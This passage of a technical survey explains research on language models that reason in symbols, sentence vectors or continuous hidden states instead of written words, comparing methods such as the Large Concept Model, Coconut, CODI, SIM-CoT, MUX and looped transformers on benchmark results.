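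Blurred text may also mislead a model. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) scrambled the meaning of the text so that DeepSeek-OCR could no longer guess words from their context, and its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Much of its apparent reading is therefore educated guessing, which works for ordinary prose but fails for a dose or a phone number. They also found that the model failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens, a serious problem for a method meant to help with long texts. DeepSeek-OCR is a small model, and a larger one might do better. DeepSeek-OCR's developers acknowledge that reading tests alone can't validate the idea, and they planned tests in which a model must find a particular fact in a long text.

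### From pictures of text to a code

Goedecke points out that it's hard to train a language model directly on pictures of text, because there is no simple equivalent of predicting the next token. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Discrete Latent Reasoning, a method that avoids this difficulty by using pictures only to build a list of codes.

They rendered about a million written solutions to math problems as images and passed them through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, the successor to DeepSeek-OCR. They then replaced each output vector with the nearest entry in a table of 10,000. A decoder learned to rebuild the original text from these entries, and the table was adjusted during training to make this easier. Enlarging the table to as many as 40,000 entries brought no further gain.

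The next step was to add the 10,000 entries to a language model's vocabulary. A model needs two things for every token: a vector to take in when the token appears in its input, and a set of weights that scores the token as a candidate for the next output. Small added layers convert each table entry into both, so the model can predict codes exactly as it predicts words. Training then had three stages:

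1. With the language model itself frozen, the added layers learned to make a string of codes prompt the model to write the matching text.
2. The whole model trained on examples made up of a question, its codes and the answer.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, the right format, and codes that passed a translation check. For the check, the decoder turned the codes into text, and a separate model tried to answer the question with that text as a guide.

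On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B used an average of 6.5 codes, compared with about 120 tokens for written reasoning. With codes, it scored 62.2%, above the 27.4% of a version trained to answer directly and the 40.0% of the best vector-based method in the comparison, but below the 83.1% of written reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.0% with codes and 69.4% with words. The 2-billion-parameter version did better with codes, scoring 34.0% compared with 29.2% with words.

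These gaps are much wider than those for Abstract Chain-of-Thought. One reason may be that IBM's models can continue their working in the answer, while these models go almost straight from the codes to the result. The widest gap was on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, where Qwen3-4B scored 19.3% with codes and 52.3% with words. The codes' limited capacity may be part of the reason. Each code carries at most 13.3 bits, so the seven codes the model used on average carry at most about 93 bits, and a single arbitrary seven-digit number takes up 23 of those.

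Chang and colleagues call their codes interpretable, meaning that the trained decoder can turn a string of them back into text, but they don't define each code. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the decoder produces "3\*60 = 180 miles" and then "180\*3 = 540 miles". The decoder doesn't see the question, so the numbers must come from the codes. It gets the units wrong, and in other examples it changes Eliza to Ethan and slices of pizza to people at a party. Chang and colleagues dismiss such errors as inconsequential, which is fair if the reader only wants to check the arithmetic.

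The arithmetic in the decoded text isn't always right either. In a problem about a tree that grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, the text multiplies the $90 cost of planting by the $1.50 price of a lemon. The model still gives the correct answer, one year, which that calculation could not have produced. Either the decoder misread the codes or the model reached the answer some other way.

Removing the translation check lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6%, so making the codes easier to translate did not reduce accuracy. But the check rewards any translation that leads another model to the right answer, whether or not it reflects how the first model reached that answer.

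### Symbols compared with vectors

Chang and colleagues argue that symbols are easier to train than continuous thoughts. If the training data supplies the right symbol for every position, the model can learn all the positions at once. With continuous thoughts, each vector depends on the one computed before it, so training often has to go through the chain step by step. But both teams found that reinforcement learning failed unless the model had first learned from written solutions how to use the symbols.

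Symbols are also easier to sample. A model assigns a probability to each one, so it can produce several different strings for the same question, and reinforcement learning can compare them. A continuous thought comes out the same every time unless someone adds noise. But choosing one symbol rules out the alternatives. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous tokens as richer and more expressive for this reason.

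The difference is greatest in logging. A string of 128 of IBM's symbols fits in 96 bytes, while 128 vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, take up about a megabyte. Although nobody can read the symbols, a log of them would record everything the model wrote. Developers could search it for a particular symbol, count how often that symbol occurs and compare one version of a model with the next.

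### Could someone publish a dictionary?

If the list of symbols is fixed, it might be possible to write a dictionary that gives each one an English meaning. But with only 64 symbols to cover mathematics, science and everyday advice, each may work more like a letter than a word. The letter "t" has no meaning by itself, but its position in a word matters, and the shuffling results show that position matters for these symbols too. A list of 10,000 is closer in size to a human vocabulary, but Chang and colleagues' decoder reads whole strings, so what each symbol contributes could still depend on its neighbours.

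Another problem is that the symbols' meanings may not be stable. IBM's symbols start out random, so a second training run might well use F for something else, and their frequencies kept shifting during reinforcement learning. Each model would need its own dictionary. Chang and colleagues freeze the table of codes during reinforcement learning, which fixes each entry's numbers but not how the model uses it. English words can drift in the same way, as "watchers" did in o3's reasoning.

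Researchers could test a dictionary by replacing a symbol with its English definition in thousands of strings and checking whether the model's answers stay the same. They could also swap one symbol for another and check whether the answer changes as the definitions predict. An entry that passed both tests would be more trustworthy than one based only on where the symbol usually appears.

Developers could also choose the meanings first and then assign a symbol to each, as Zhao and colleagues in effect did when they merged stock phrases into single tokens. That saved only 8.1%, while IBM's undefined symbols cut the total on MATH-500 by about 91%. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and IBM's method discards the written reasoning. A dictionary of whole reasoning steps, such as "assume the opposite" or "check the units", might save more than stock phrases do, but the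 model would still need a way to write each problem's numbers and names.

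## Predicting whole sentences as single vectors

Meta's Large Concept Model, released in December 2024, was the first large attempt to build a language model around units that its developers call concepts. Each of its steps is a vector that can stand for any sentence, rather than a symbol from a fixed list.

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) give the example of a researcher who delivers the same fifteen-minute talk several times. The wording, and perhaps the language, changes each time, but the flow of ideas stays the same. They wanted a model that would predict the flow of ideas and leave the wording to a separate program. They define a concept as "an abstract atomic idea" and, as a first approximation, treat each sentence as one concept.

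### From a sentence to a vector and back

The system works in four steps:

1. A program splits the text into sentences and breaks up any that run past 200 characters.
2. An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. The concept model reads the vectors so far and predicts the next one.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into a sentence, in any of 200 languages.

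The developers of SONAR, an earlier Meta system, trained its encoder and decoder together, largely on translation into and out of English, and passed only one fixed-size vector between them. That vector therefore has to represent the whole sentence's meaning, and a Welsh sentence and its English translation get similar vectors. The encoder also accepts speech in 76 languages.

Barrault and colleagues left SONAR unchanged and trained only the model between its encoder and decoder, which gets no information about the language of the text. Once the model has predicted the vectors for a paragraph, the decoder can write that paragraph in both French and Hindi from the same vectors. To teach the model when to stop, they ended every training document with the sentence "End of text." The system stops when a predicted vector is close enough to the vector for that sentence.

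### Why the average of two sentences fails

The simplest version of the model learns by reducing the squared distance between its prediction and the vector of the real next sentence:

L(θ) = E<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> ‖f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n−1</sub>; θ) − x<sub>n</sub>‖²

Here x<sub>n</sub> is the vector of the n-th sentence in a document, f is the model, θ stands for its adjustable numbers, and E<sub>x</sub> is the average over training documents.

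When several continuations are plausible, this objective favours predicting their average. Suppose a story reads "She opened the door", and the next sentence is equally likely to be about a dog running out (vector a) or rain blowing in (vector b). If the model predicts a, its expected loss is ‖a − b‖²/2, because it is exactly right half the time and off by ‖a − b‖ the other half. If it predicts the midpoint, its expected loss is only ‖a − b‖²/4. The model therefore learns to predict the midpoint, which may not be the vector of any sensible sentence. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because it gives each possible token its own probability and then picks one.

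One remedy is diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the researchers mix the real next vector x with random noise ε:

x<sup>t</sup> = α<sub>t</sub>x + σ<sub>t</sub>ε

The weights α<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub> set the proportions of vector and noise. The model takes the noisy vector and the earlier sentences as input and learns to recover x. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 40 steps. The loss is still a squared distance, so the first steps move towards something like an average. But the random starting point shifts the vector slightly towards the dog or the rain, and each later step makes the other option less likely. Barrault and colleagues built a "One-Tower" version, in which a single network processes the context and removes the noise, and a "Two-Tower" version, which uses a separate network for each task.

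The other remedy is to quantise the vector, which means building it from a fixed stock of parts. The model picks one of 8,192 entries from a table, then picks one from a second table to correct the remaining error, and so on through 64 tables. It can then choose among fixed options, much as a language model chooses a token. The resulting code is longer than the text it stands for. It takes 832 bits (64 choices of 13 bits each), while the sentences in Meta's main training set average about 19 tokens, or roughly 320 bits at 17 bits per token. Even with all 64 tables, SONAR's original decoder reached only about 70% of the reconstruction score it achieved with unquantised vectors. Barrault and colleagues point out that SONAR's training had not prepared its vectors for quantisation.

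The table compares the versions, each with about 1.6 billion parameters. The distances come from predicting the next sentence of web text. The coherence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from stories the models wrote after further training.

| Version | Distance from the real next sentence | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance only | 0.204 | 0.261 | 0.482 |
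| Diffusion, One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.938 |
| Quantised, predicts a vector and picks nearby entries | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.847 |
| Quantised, predicts table entries directly | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary word-by-word model (1.4 billion parameters) | n/a | n/a | 0.984 |

The simplest version's predictions came closest to the real next vector, as its training would suggest. But this advantage vanished once the decoder turned the predictions into sentences, and its stories were by far the least coherent. Diffusion largely fixed the averaging problem, though it seems to have encouraged repetition. The diffusion models' predicted sentences were more than twice as similar to something earlier in the text as the real next sentences were.

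### What the full-size model achieved

Barrault and colleagues then trained a Two-Tower model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or 142.4 billion sentences. They compared its summaries of two sets of news articles with those of similarly sized models. The overlap score (ROUGE-L) measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human-written one. Separate classifiers estimated how fluent each summary was and whether it captured the article's main ideas.

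| | CNN/Daily Mail: overlap, fluency, main ideas | XSum: overlap, fluency, main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | 36.5, 0.77, 0.46 | 23.7, 0.68, 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.1, 0.97, 0.68 | 21.2, 0.92, 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0, 0.97, 0.69 | 20.4, 0.94, 0.66 |
| Human-written summaries | 100, 0.85, 0.59 | 100, 0.99, 0.42 |

The concept model had the best overlap score of the three and the worst scores for fluency and main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suspect the classifiers favour text from ordinary language models, since human summaries also score below the models on several measures. That doesn't explain the fluency gap on XSum, where the human summaries scored 0.99 and the concept model 0.68. Graphcore Research's *Large Concept Models*, a review of the work, says it is difficult to draw conclusions from these comparisons, partly because the classifier that checks whether a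 summary sticks to its source is very sensitive to leaked test data.

The multilingual results were stronger. The concept model had trained only on English, yet it could summarise news in 42 languages. Its average overlap score was 20.2 across the six languages that both models officially support, compared with 19.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 30.4 in Vietnamese and above 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh. Much of this success came from SONAR, which had already learned these languages. Still, the results show that a skill learned on English sentence vectors can carry over to vectors from other languages.

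Barrault and colleagues acknowledged "a long path" to matching the leading models of 2024 and expected to need more than 70 billion parameters. They tested their method on writing summaries and stories and on expanding summaries into longer texts, but not on mathematics or code. They thought it might be at a disadvantage in those two areas because ordinary training explicitly lowers the probability of every wrong token, which seems to matter when an answer has to be exact.

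### Learning from words again

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, kept the sentence vectors but changed how the model learns. Their model predicts a vector and passes it through SONAR's unchanged decoder, which gives a probability for each token of the real next sentence. The loss is

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(s<sub>t,i</sub>)

where s<sub>t,i</sub> is the i-th token of sentence t. Training works backwards through the decoder to find out how the vector should have differed. A midpoint that decodes to nonsense now costs the model a great deal, because nonsense makes the real sentence improbable. The model also produces each vector in one go, with no noise to remove. AIRI, the research institute behind the project, describes the simplest Large Concept Model as unstable and the diffusion version as no faster than ordinary models.

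The change helped. Dragunov and colleagues trained models with up to 900 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o grade the results for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. SONAR-LLM beat both kinds of Large Concept Model, but an ordinary word-by-word model did best. They also tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on writing summaries. On XSum, SONAR-LLM's overlap score was 19.3, compared with 18.9 for the word-by-word model and about 12 for the Large Concept Models. On CNN/Daily Mail, where good summaries copy more from the article, SONAR-LLM scored 16.0 and the word-by-word model scored 18.7.

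Larger models may not close the gap. In the fitted curves, loss falls more steeply with size for the word-by-word model (an exponent of 0.79) than for SONAR-LLM (0.57). But each curve is based on small models, with only one training run per model. Dragunov and colleagues did not test mathematics, code or languages other than English.

They also estimate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than an ordinary model once a text passes about 4,096 tokens. A transformer compares every position with every earlier one, so a sequence 1/19 as long needs about 1/361 as many comparisons, although encoding and decoding also take computation. The estimate assumes sentences of 60 tokens, about three times the average in Meta's data. With shorter sentences, the saving would begin only in longer texts.

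### Images and video in the same space

OmniSONAR, a newer version of SONAR, covers text in about 1,500 languages and speech in 177. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) added images and video to the SONAR space by training a vision encoder to give each picture or clip nearly the same vector as its caption.

Qiu and colleagues first gave that model video clips as vectors, without training it on any images. Its captions scored 25.5 for overlap with reference captions on one test, compared with 31.2 for the best specialised model. They then trained it further on visual tasks and called the result V-LCM. It scored 63.9 on one set of questions about videos, where the best rival scored 54.2. It did worse on questions about images of documents (34.1 against 57.4) and on illustrated science questions (76.2% against 93.1%). In tests across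 62 languages, it beat two vision models of similar size in all but Dutch.

Some of V-LCM's advantage probably comes from the choice of test. Qiu and colleagues trained it on M3IT, the collection of tasks from which the test questions were taken, so it could have learned the expected style of answer. They also had to use the older SONAR space because the Large Concept Model was trained in it, so the experiments don't show how well V-LCM would handle the 1,500 languages that OmniSONAR covers.

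One of their experiments bears on whether words lose information. They had the original concept model summarise videos in two ways. In one, it received the video vectors directly. In the other, SONAR first turned each vector into a written caption and then encoded the caption as a new vector. The direct route gave better summaries for short, medium and long videos, and the caption route got worse as the videos got longer. So the captions lost something useful, though more detailed captions or a better decoder might have kept it.

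### Is a sentence a concept?

The delivery robot's instruction, "take the parcel through the side door unless the dog is loose", is one sentence but involves at least a parcel, a door, a dog and a condition. If someone rewrites it as "Take the parcel through the side door. If the dog is loose, don't", it becomes two "concepts", although the overall meaning is the same. The boundary between concepts depends on punctuation, and a translator could easily put it somewhere else.

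Barrault and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, but that cutting it into smaller pieces doesn't necessarily separate them. Vectors of the same fixed size also have to hold both two-word replies and dense definitions. In the paper's own tests, small errors in a vector could change the decoded meaning drastically.

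A deeper problem is that most sentences in a large collection of text appear only once, whereas concepts are useful because they recur. A child who has learned "dog" can apply the concept to the next dog, but a model that predicts sentence vectors rarely sees the same unit twice, so it must learn from similarities between neighbouring vectors. More abstract units would recur more often, but they would tend to drop names and numbers, which many tasks need.

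A model can instead learn its own units. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) introduces ConceptLM, which learns a vocabulary of concepts together with the language model. ConceptLM predicts a concept and uses it to guide token prediction, so it still writes word by word. In one comparison, a baseline averaged 38.4% on nine benchmarks, ConceptLM 39.6%, and ConceptLM with an extra loss for its concept vocabulary 39.8%. The gains are small, but this approach doesn't require a single vector to encode every word of a sentence. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) builds on this work and reports that researchers had trained ConceptLM from scratch at up to 1.5 billion parameters and added the method to an existing model with 8 billion.

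A model can learn what units mean without learning how long they should be. MegaByte, an earlier design that the technical report cites, divides text into blocks of equal byte length, regardless of where ideas begin and end. A model that set its own boundaries could use one unit for a stock phrase and five for a definition. Such a model is harder to train because a boundary is either there or not, and training works best on quantities that can change by small amounts. Barrault and colleagues call better splitting, or several vectors per sentence, a major direction for future research.

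### Do bigger steps make better plans?

Barrault and colleagues argue that because people outline long documents before writing them, a model with an explicit hierarchy should produce more coherent long texts. But predicting the next sentence differs from making an outline, because the model still commits to each sentence before it predicts the next. Models that predict sentences and models that predict words may both plan further ahead internally.

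The direct comparisons don't favour sentence vectors. In Meta's story test, the word-by-word model was slightly more coherent than the best concept model, and in the TinyStories test GPT-4o judged the word-by-word model better. When summarising documents of about 5,000 words at 5% of their length, the Large Concept Model scored 26.9 for overlap, better than Gemma-7B (25.2) and Mistral-7B (21.4) but far behind Llama-3.1-8B (37.7). At 20% of the length, Llama's lead grew to 15 points. The concept model was trained on few long documents, so the result may reflect its data as much as its design.

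Barrault and colleagues also trained a version that plans explicitly. It marks the end of each paragraph, then predicts a "plan" vector, a short description of the next topic, before continuing. On a scale from 0 to 5, its stories averaged 2.82 for coherence, compared with 2.74 for a concept model without plans. The difference was statistically significant but small, since scores within each group varied by 0.6 to 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the topic descriptions for training and also graded the stories, so it may have favoured texts organised in its own way.

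Both models in this experiment used sentence vectors, so the result is evidence for planning more than for the vectors. A word-by-word model can also plan by first writing an outline in ordinary sentences, but Barrault and colleagues did not compare their planner with a model that did this.

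## Feeding a model's own vectors back into it

The Large Concept Model uses a separate encoder to turn sentences into vectors. A language model can work without one by feeding its own hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a word. Hidden states used this way are called continuous thoughts.

Researchers can use models of this kind to test the last two premises of the case for efficiency: that the information a model discards when it picks a word would have helped it later, and that the gain outweighs the resources spent on training.

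### The Coconut method

The best-known early version is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and later methods have overtaken its results. The change to the model is tiny:

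Reasoning in words: next input = e(w), where the model picks token w according to softmax(Wh<sub>t</sub>)

Continuous thought: next input = h<sub>t</sub>

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state at position t, W is the weights that score every token in the vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and e(w) is the input vector for token w. One special token switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to text.

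Training is harder because nobody knows what the right vectors are, so there are no examples to copy. Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and replaced them with vectors in stages. In one problem, John pays $100 each time he has his lawn cut from 4 inches to 2, the grass grows half an inch a month, and the question is how much he pays per year. The written solution is four equations: 4 − 2 = 2, 2/0.5 = 4, 12/4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first equation and the model writes the other three. Two more stages replace the second and third equations with two vectors each. A final stage removes the remaining text, so the model goes straight from six vectors to "300".

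Zou and colleagues write the loss at stage k as

L<sup>(k)</sup> = E[−log p(S<sup>(k+1…M)</sup> | h<sub>k</sub>, x)]

where x is the question, h<sub>k</sub> is the latest vector and S<sup>(k+1…M)</sup> is the part of the written solution that remains. The loss doesn't require a vector to restate the equation it replaced. It only rewards vectors that help the model predict what comes next.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and two logic tests built from made-up categories. In ProsQA, the harder logic test, the model reads a jumble of statements such as "Every shumpus is a rempus" and picks which of two categories someone belongs to. The token counts below include the vectors.

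| Training | GSM8K: accuracy, tokens | ProntoQA: accuracy, tokens | ProsQA: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 | 98.8%, 92.5 | 77.5%, 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5%, 2.2 | 93.8%, 3.0 | 76.7%, 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 | 99.8%, 9.0 | 97.0%, 14.2 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed text | 21.6%, 2.3 | 99.9%, 3.0 | 95.5%, 8.2 |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of vectors | 24.1%, 2.2 | 100.0%, 3.0 | 96.6%, 8.2 |
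| Vectors from the start, no stages | 14.4%, 8.2 | 52.4%, 9.0 | 76.1%, 14.2 |

Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning on GSM8K but faster, taking 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. The written solutions were already very short, because the training data contained only equations, without the "glue" words that advocates of reasoning in vectors complain about.

Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, but a model trained in the same stages with nothing in place of the removed text scored 95.5%. Gradually removing the written steps therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and Coconut's score is weak evidence that vectors help a model keep its options open. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tests. On GSM8K, however, Coconut scored ten points higher than the version with pause tokens.

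The method did not transfer well to larger models. With one vector per equation, Llama 3.2-3B scored 31.7% on GSM8K, compared with 26.0% when it answered directly, and Llama 3-8B scored 43.6%, compared with 42.2%. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language.

### One vector, several routes

A continuous thought might still be useful for search, because one vector can represent several possibilities at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen when a model must decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

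Suppose a parcel starts at depot S, and lorries run only from S to A, S to B, A to C, B to D, D to E and F to C. Can the parcel reach E or F? A written chain of thought that names one depot at a time might go from S to A to C, reach a dead end, and have to start again with B.

In Zhu and colleagues' construction, every depot has its own direction in the vector, and the thought after c steps is

t<sub>c</sub> = (1/√|V<sub>c</sub>|) Σ<sub>v∈V<sub>c</sub></sub> u<sub>v</sub>

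where V<sub>c</sub> is the set of depots within c lorry rides of the start, |V<sub>c</sub>| is the number of depots in it, and u<sub>v</sub> is the direction for depot v. The square root keeps the vector's length at 1. For the parcel, with one entry per depot:

| Thought | Depots within reach | Entries for S, A, B, C, D, E, F |
|---|---|---|
| t<sub>0</sub> | S | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| t<sub>1</sub> | S, A, B | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
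| t<sub>2</sub> | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0 |
| t<sub>3</sub> | S, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0 |

A two-layer transformer can carry out each of these steps. Its first layer gathers the start and end of each lorry route into one place. Its second layer compares the current thought with the start of each route. For t<sub>1</sub>, the routes leaving S, A and B match, while those leaving D and F do not. The layer then adds the ends of the matching routes to the vector, which brings in C and D. A last operation deletes faint entries and makes the others equal. To answer, the model compares t<sub>3</sub> with the two candidates and gets 0.41 for E and 0 for F.

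Zhu and colleagues prove that this works for any network up to a set size, in a number of steps equal to the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points. In the best known result for written reasoning, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many.

The construction also assumes that a vector has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, so that no two directions overlap. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its directions have to overlap somewhat. Entries also shrink as the set grows. With 100 depots in reach, each gets 0.1, which the model has to distinguish from noise. Finally, t<sub>3</sub> records that the parcel can reach E but not by which route, although the model could work that out from the earlier thoughts.

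A network can learn something similar through training. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts, while networks that reasoned in writing scored about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve. When computing its first thought, the network gave statements that led on from the starting point an average attention score of 2.12, and other statements 0.04. By the fourth thought these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but statements on the correct route got 2.23. So the learned vectors were an uneven mixture that increasingly favoured the right answer. The same thing happened when the researchers trained the network on randomly chosen points at the right distance instead of points on the correct route.

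These measurements are better evidence of parallel search than Coconut's accuracy is. But the main comparison leaves out the control that did so well on the full ProsQA test, a model trained in the same stages without vectors.

### Giving each vector something to learn

Coconut's final stage gives the vectors feedback only through the answer. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better-informed work. The same model does two tasks. As "teacher", it reads the question, writes out its reasoning and answers. As "student", it produces six continuous thoughts and answers. Training then pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". The full loss is

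L = αL<sub>teacher</sub> + βL<sub>student</sub> + γL<sub>KD</sub>

The first two terms measure how well the model predicts the correct text in each task, and L<sub>KD</sub> is the distance between the two sets of vectors at the colon, averaged over all layers. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

The colon is a useful place to compare vectors because the teacher's vectors there already reflect all its written reasoning. Shen and colleagues removed the last step from that reasoning because the teacher could otherwise copy that step's result. When they kept the step, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without L<sub>KD</sub>, it fell to 24.5%.

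CODI still leaves the model to work out what each vector should do. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *SIM-CoT* how this can go wrong with Coconut. Its accuracy generally improved as they increased the number of continuous thoughts from one to four, then fell to 12.5% at five. The vectors had become nearly identical. They still held numbers from the problem but had lost almost all information about whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide.

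SIM-CoT prevents this with a second network, which sees a single vector and has to write the equation that the vector stands for. The error in that equation feeds back into the main model:

L<sub>step</sub> = −Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>k,t</sub> | z<sub>k</sub>, y<sub>k,<t</sub>)

Here z<sub>k</sub> is the k-th vector, y<sub>k,t</sub> is the t-th token of the k-th equation, and y<sub>k,<t</sub> are the tokens before it. Two vectors that have to produce different equations can't become identical. SIM-CoT discards the second network after training, so it doesn't slow the model down. The method remained stable with 8 and 16 vectors, and raised Coconut's score on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% that written reasoning scored in the same experiments.

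Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, get a similar effect without a second network. Their method turns each written step into a list of proportions over the vocabulary:

mux(r) = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> onehot(r<sup>j</sup>), with α<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>j</sub>/Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> w<sub>ℓ</sub>

where r<sup>j</sup> is the j-th token of the step, onehot(r<sup>j</sup>) is a list with a 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and w<sub>j</sub> is a weight that depends on position. With equal weights, "5 − 3" and "3 − 5" would come out the same, one third for each of the three tokens. The default weights shrink by a tenth at each position (1, 0.9, 0.81). "5 − 3" then becomes 37% "5", 33% "−" and 30% "3", while "3 − 5" gives 37% to "3" and 30% to "5". As long as no two sets of positions have the same total weight, the original step can be recovered exactly, even if a token occurs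 twice. Training pushes the model's next-token probabilities at each continuous thought towards these proportions, but the model still passes on the full hidden state.

Suleymanzade and colleagues' figures for GSM8K show how the methods compare at different sizes. All the models trained on bare equations.

| Model | Answer only | CODI | SIM-CoT (with CODI) | MUX | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
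| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 71.7% |

Each method improves on the one before at the three larger sizes, but written reasoning still scores highest at all three. SIM-CoT's abstract describes closing the gap on larger models, but the gap was still more than seven points at 8 billion parameters. The results are better on problems unlike those in training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, MUX beat written reasoning on three other sets of arithmetic problems, by 80.1% to 73.1% on SVAMP and by smaller margins on the other two. Each result for the two larger models comes from a single training run.

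The written reasoning in this table is also weaker than it could be, because it consists of bare equations that average only about 27 tokens per problem. Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.2% with ordinary written reasoning in Xia and colleagues' tests of deleting tokens. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently, but it suggests that vectors at this size can get a mediocre score with very little computation and can't yet match a model that writes as much as it needs.

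The methods also work poorly with wordier solutions. When Suleymanzade and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on solutions in ordinary sentences, SIM-CoT scored 28.4%, below the 30.9% for answering directly, but MUX scored 50.3%, close to the 53.2% for written reasoning.

### Looped layers

A model can also do more computation per token by running some of its layers more than once. Suppose a network has four layers and runs the middle two three times. Each token then passes through 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8 layers, although the network stores weights for only four. The output of the third layer goes back into the second as a vector, so the model doesn't have to turn it into a word.

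Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) tried this at a larger scale in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests rose, sometimes sharply, as they let it loop more, up to the computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use, though this doesn't mean it matched such a model's accuracy. Unlike Coconut and its successors, the model didn't need worked solutions for training, because it learned to use the loops while learning to predict ordinary text. Users can run more loops on harder problems.

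Looping saves storage for weights but not time. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each extra loop requires another full pass through the repeated layers, so the delay grows in proportion to the number of loops. Memory use grows too, because a standard looped model stores another set of vectors for each loop to use when processing later tokens. The four-layer network above would store eight layers' worth of these vectors, twice as many as without looping. *LoopCoder-v2* warns that the added memory makes models with many loops impractical on phones and other devices with little memory.

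Looped layers attracted wide attention in September 2026 because of rumours about the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, asks whether looping is related to hiding a model's chain of thought. The answer depends on how much computation the model can do between written tokens.

If the four-layer network always stops after three loops, it does eight layers of work and then has to pick a token. It still has to write something down to solve any problem that needs a longer sequence of dependent steps. A network that feeds its final vector back in as the next input has no such limit. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, a plain four-layer network could do 4,000 layers of work without writing a word.

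The amount of hidden computation depends on the limit a design sets, not on its mechanism. Coconut's continuous thought is limited to six vectors, while a looped network that could repeat its layers thousands of times for one token would allow as much hidden computation as an unlimited chain of vectors. It is therefore better to compare designs by how many sequential layers of computation they can run between visible tokens than by whether they are "latent".

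### Does the extra information help?

Counting layers in the same way shows why the third premise is hard to test. Coconut passes on more information at each step than written reasoning does, but it takes fewer steps. GPT-2 has twelve layers, so six continuous thoughts and one further pass to start the answer give it 7 × 12 = 84 layers of dependent computation, while 25 written tokens give it about 300. CODI almost matched written reasoning on GPT-2 with less than a third of the depth, so the richer vectors seem to make up for much of the lost computation.

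Coconut's ten-point lead over pause tokens on GSM8K doesn't isolate the value of the information in its vectors, because a continuous thought carries a result back to the first layer and a pause token doesn't. Hao and colleagues' comparison with partly written solutions comes closer. They trained models to skip the first one, two or three equations and write the rest, and accuracy fell quickly. It fell much less when two vectors replaced each skipped equation. Solutions that included vectors were therefore more accurate than solutions of similar total length written only in words.

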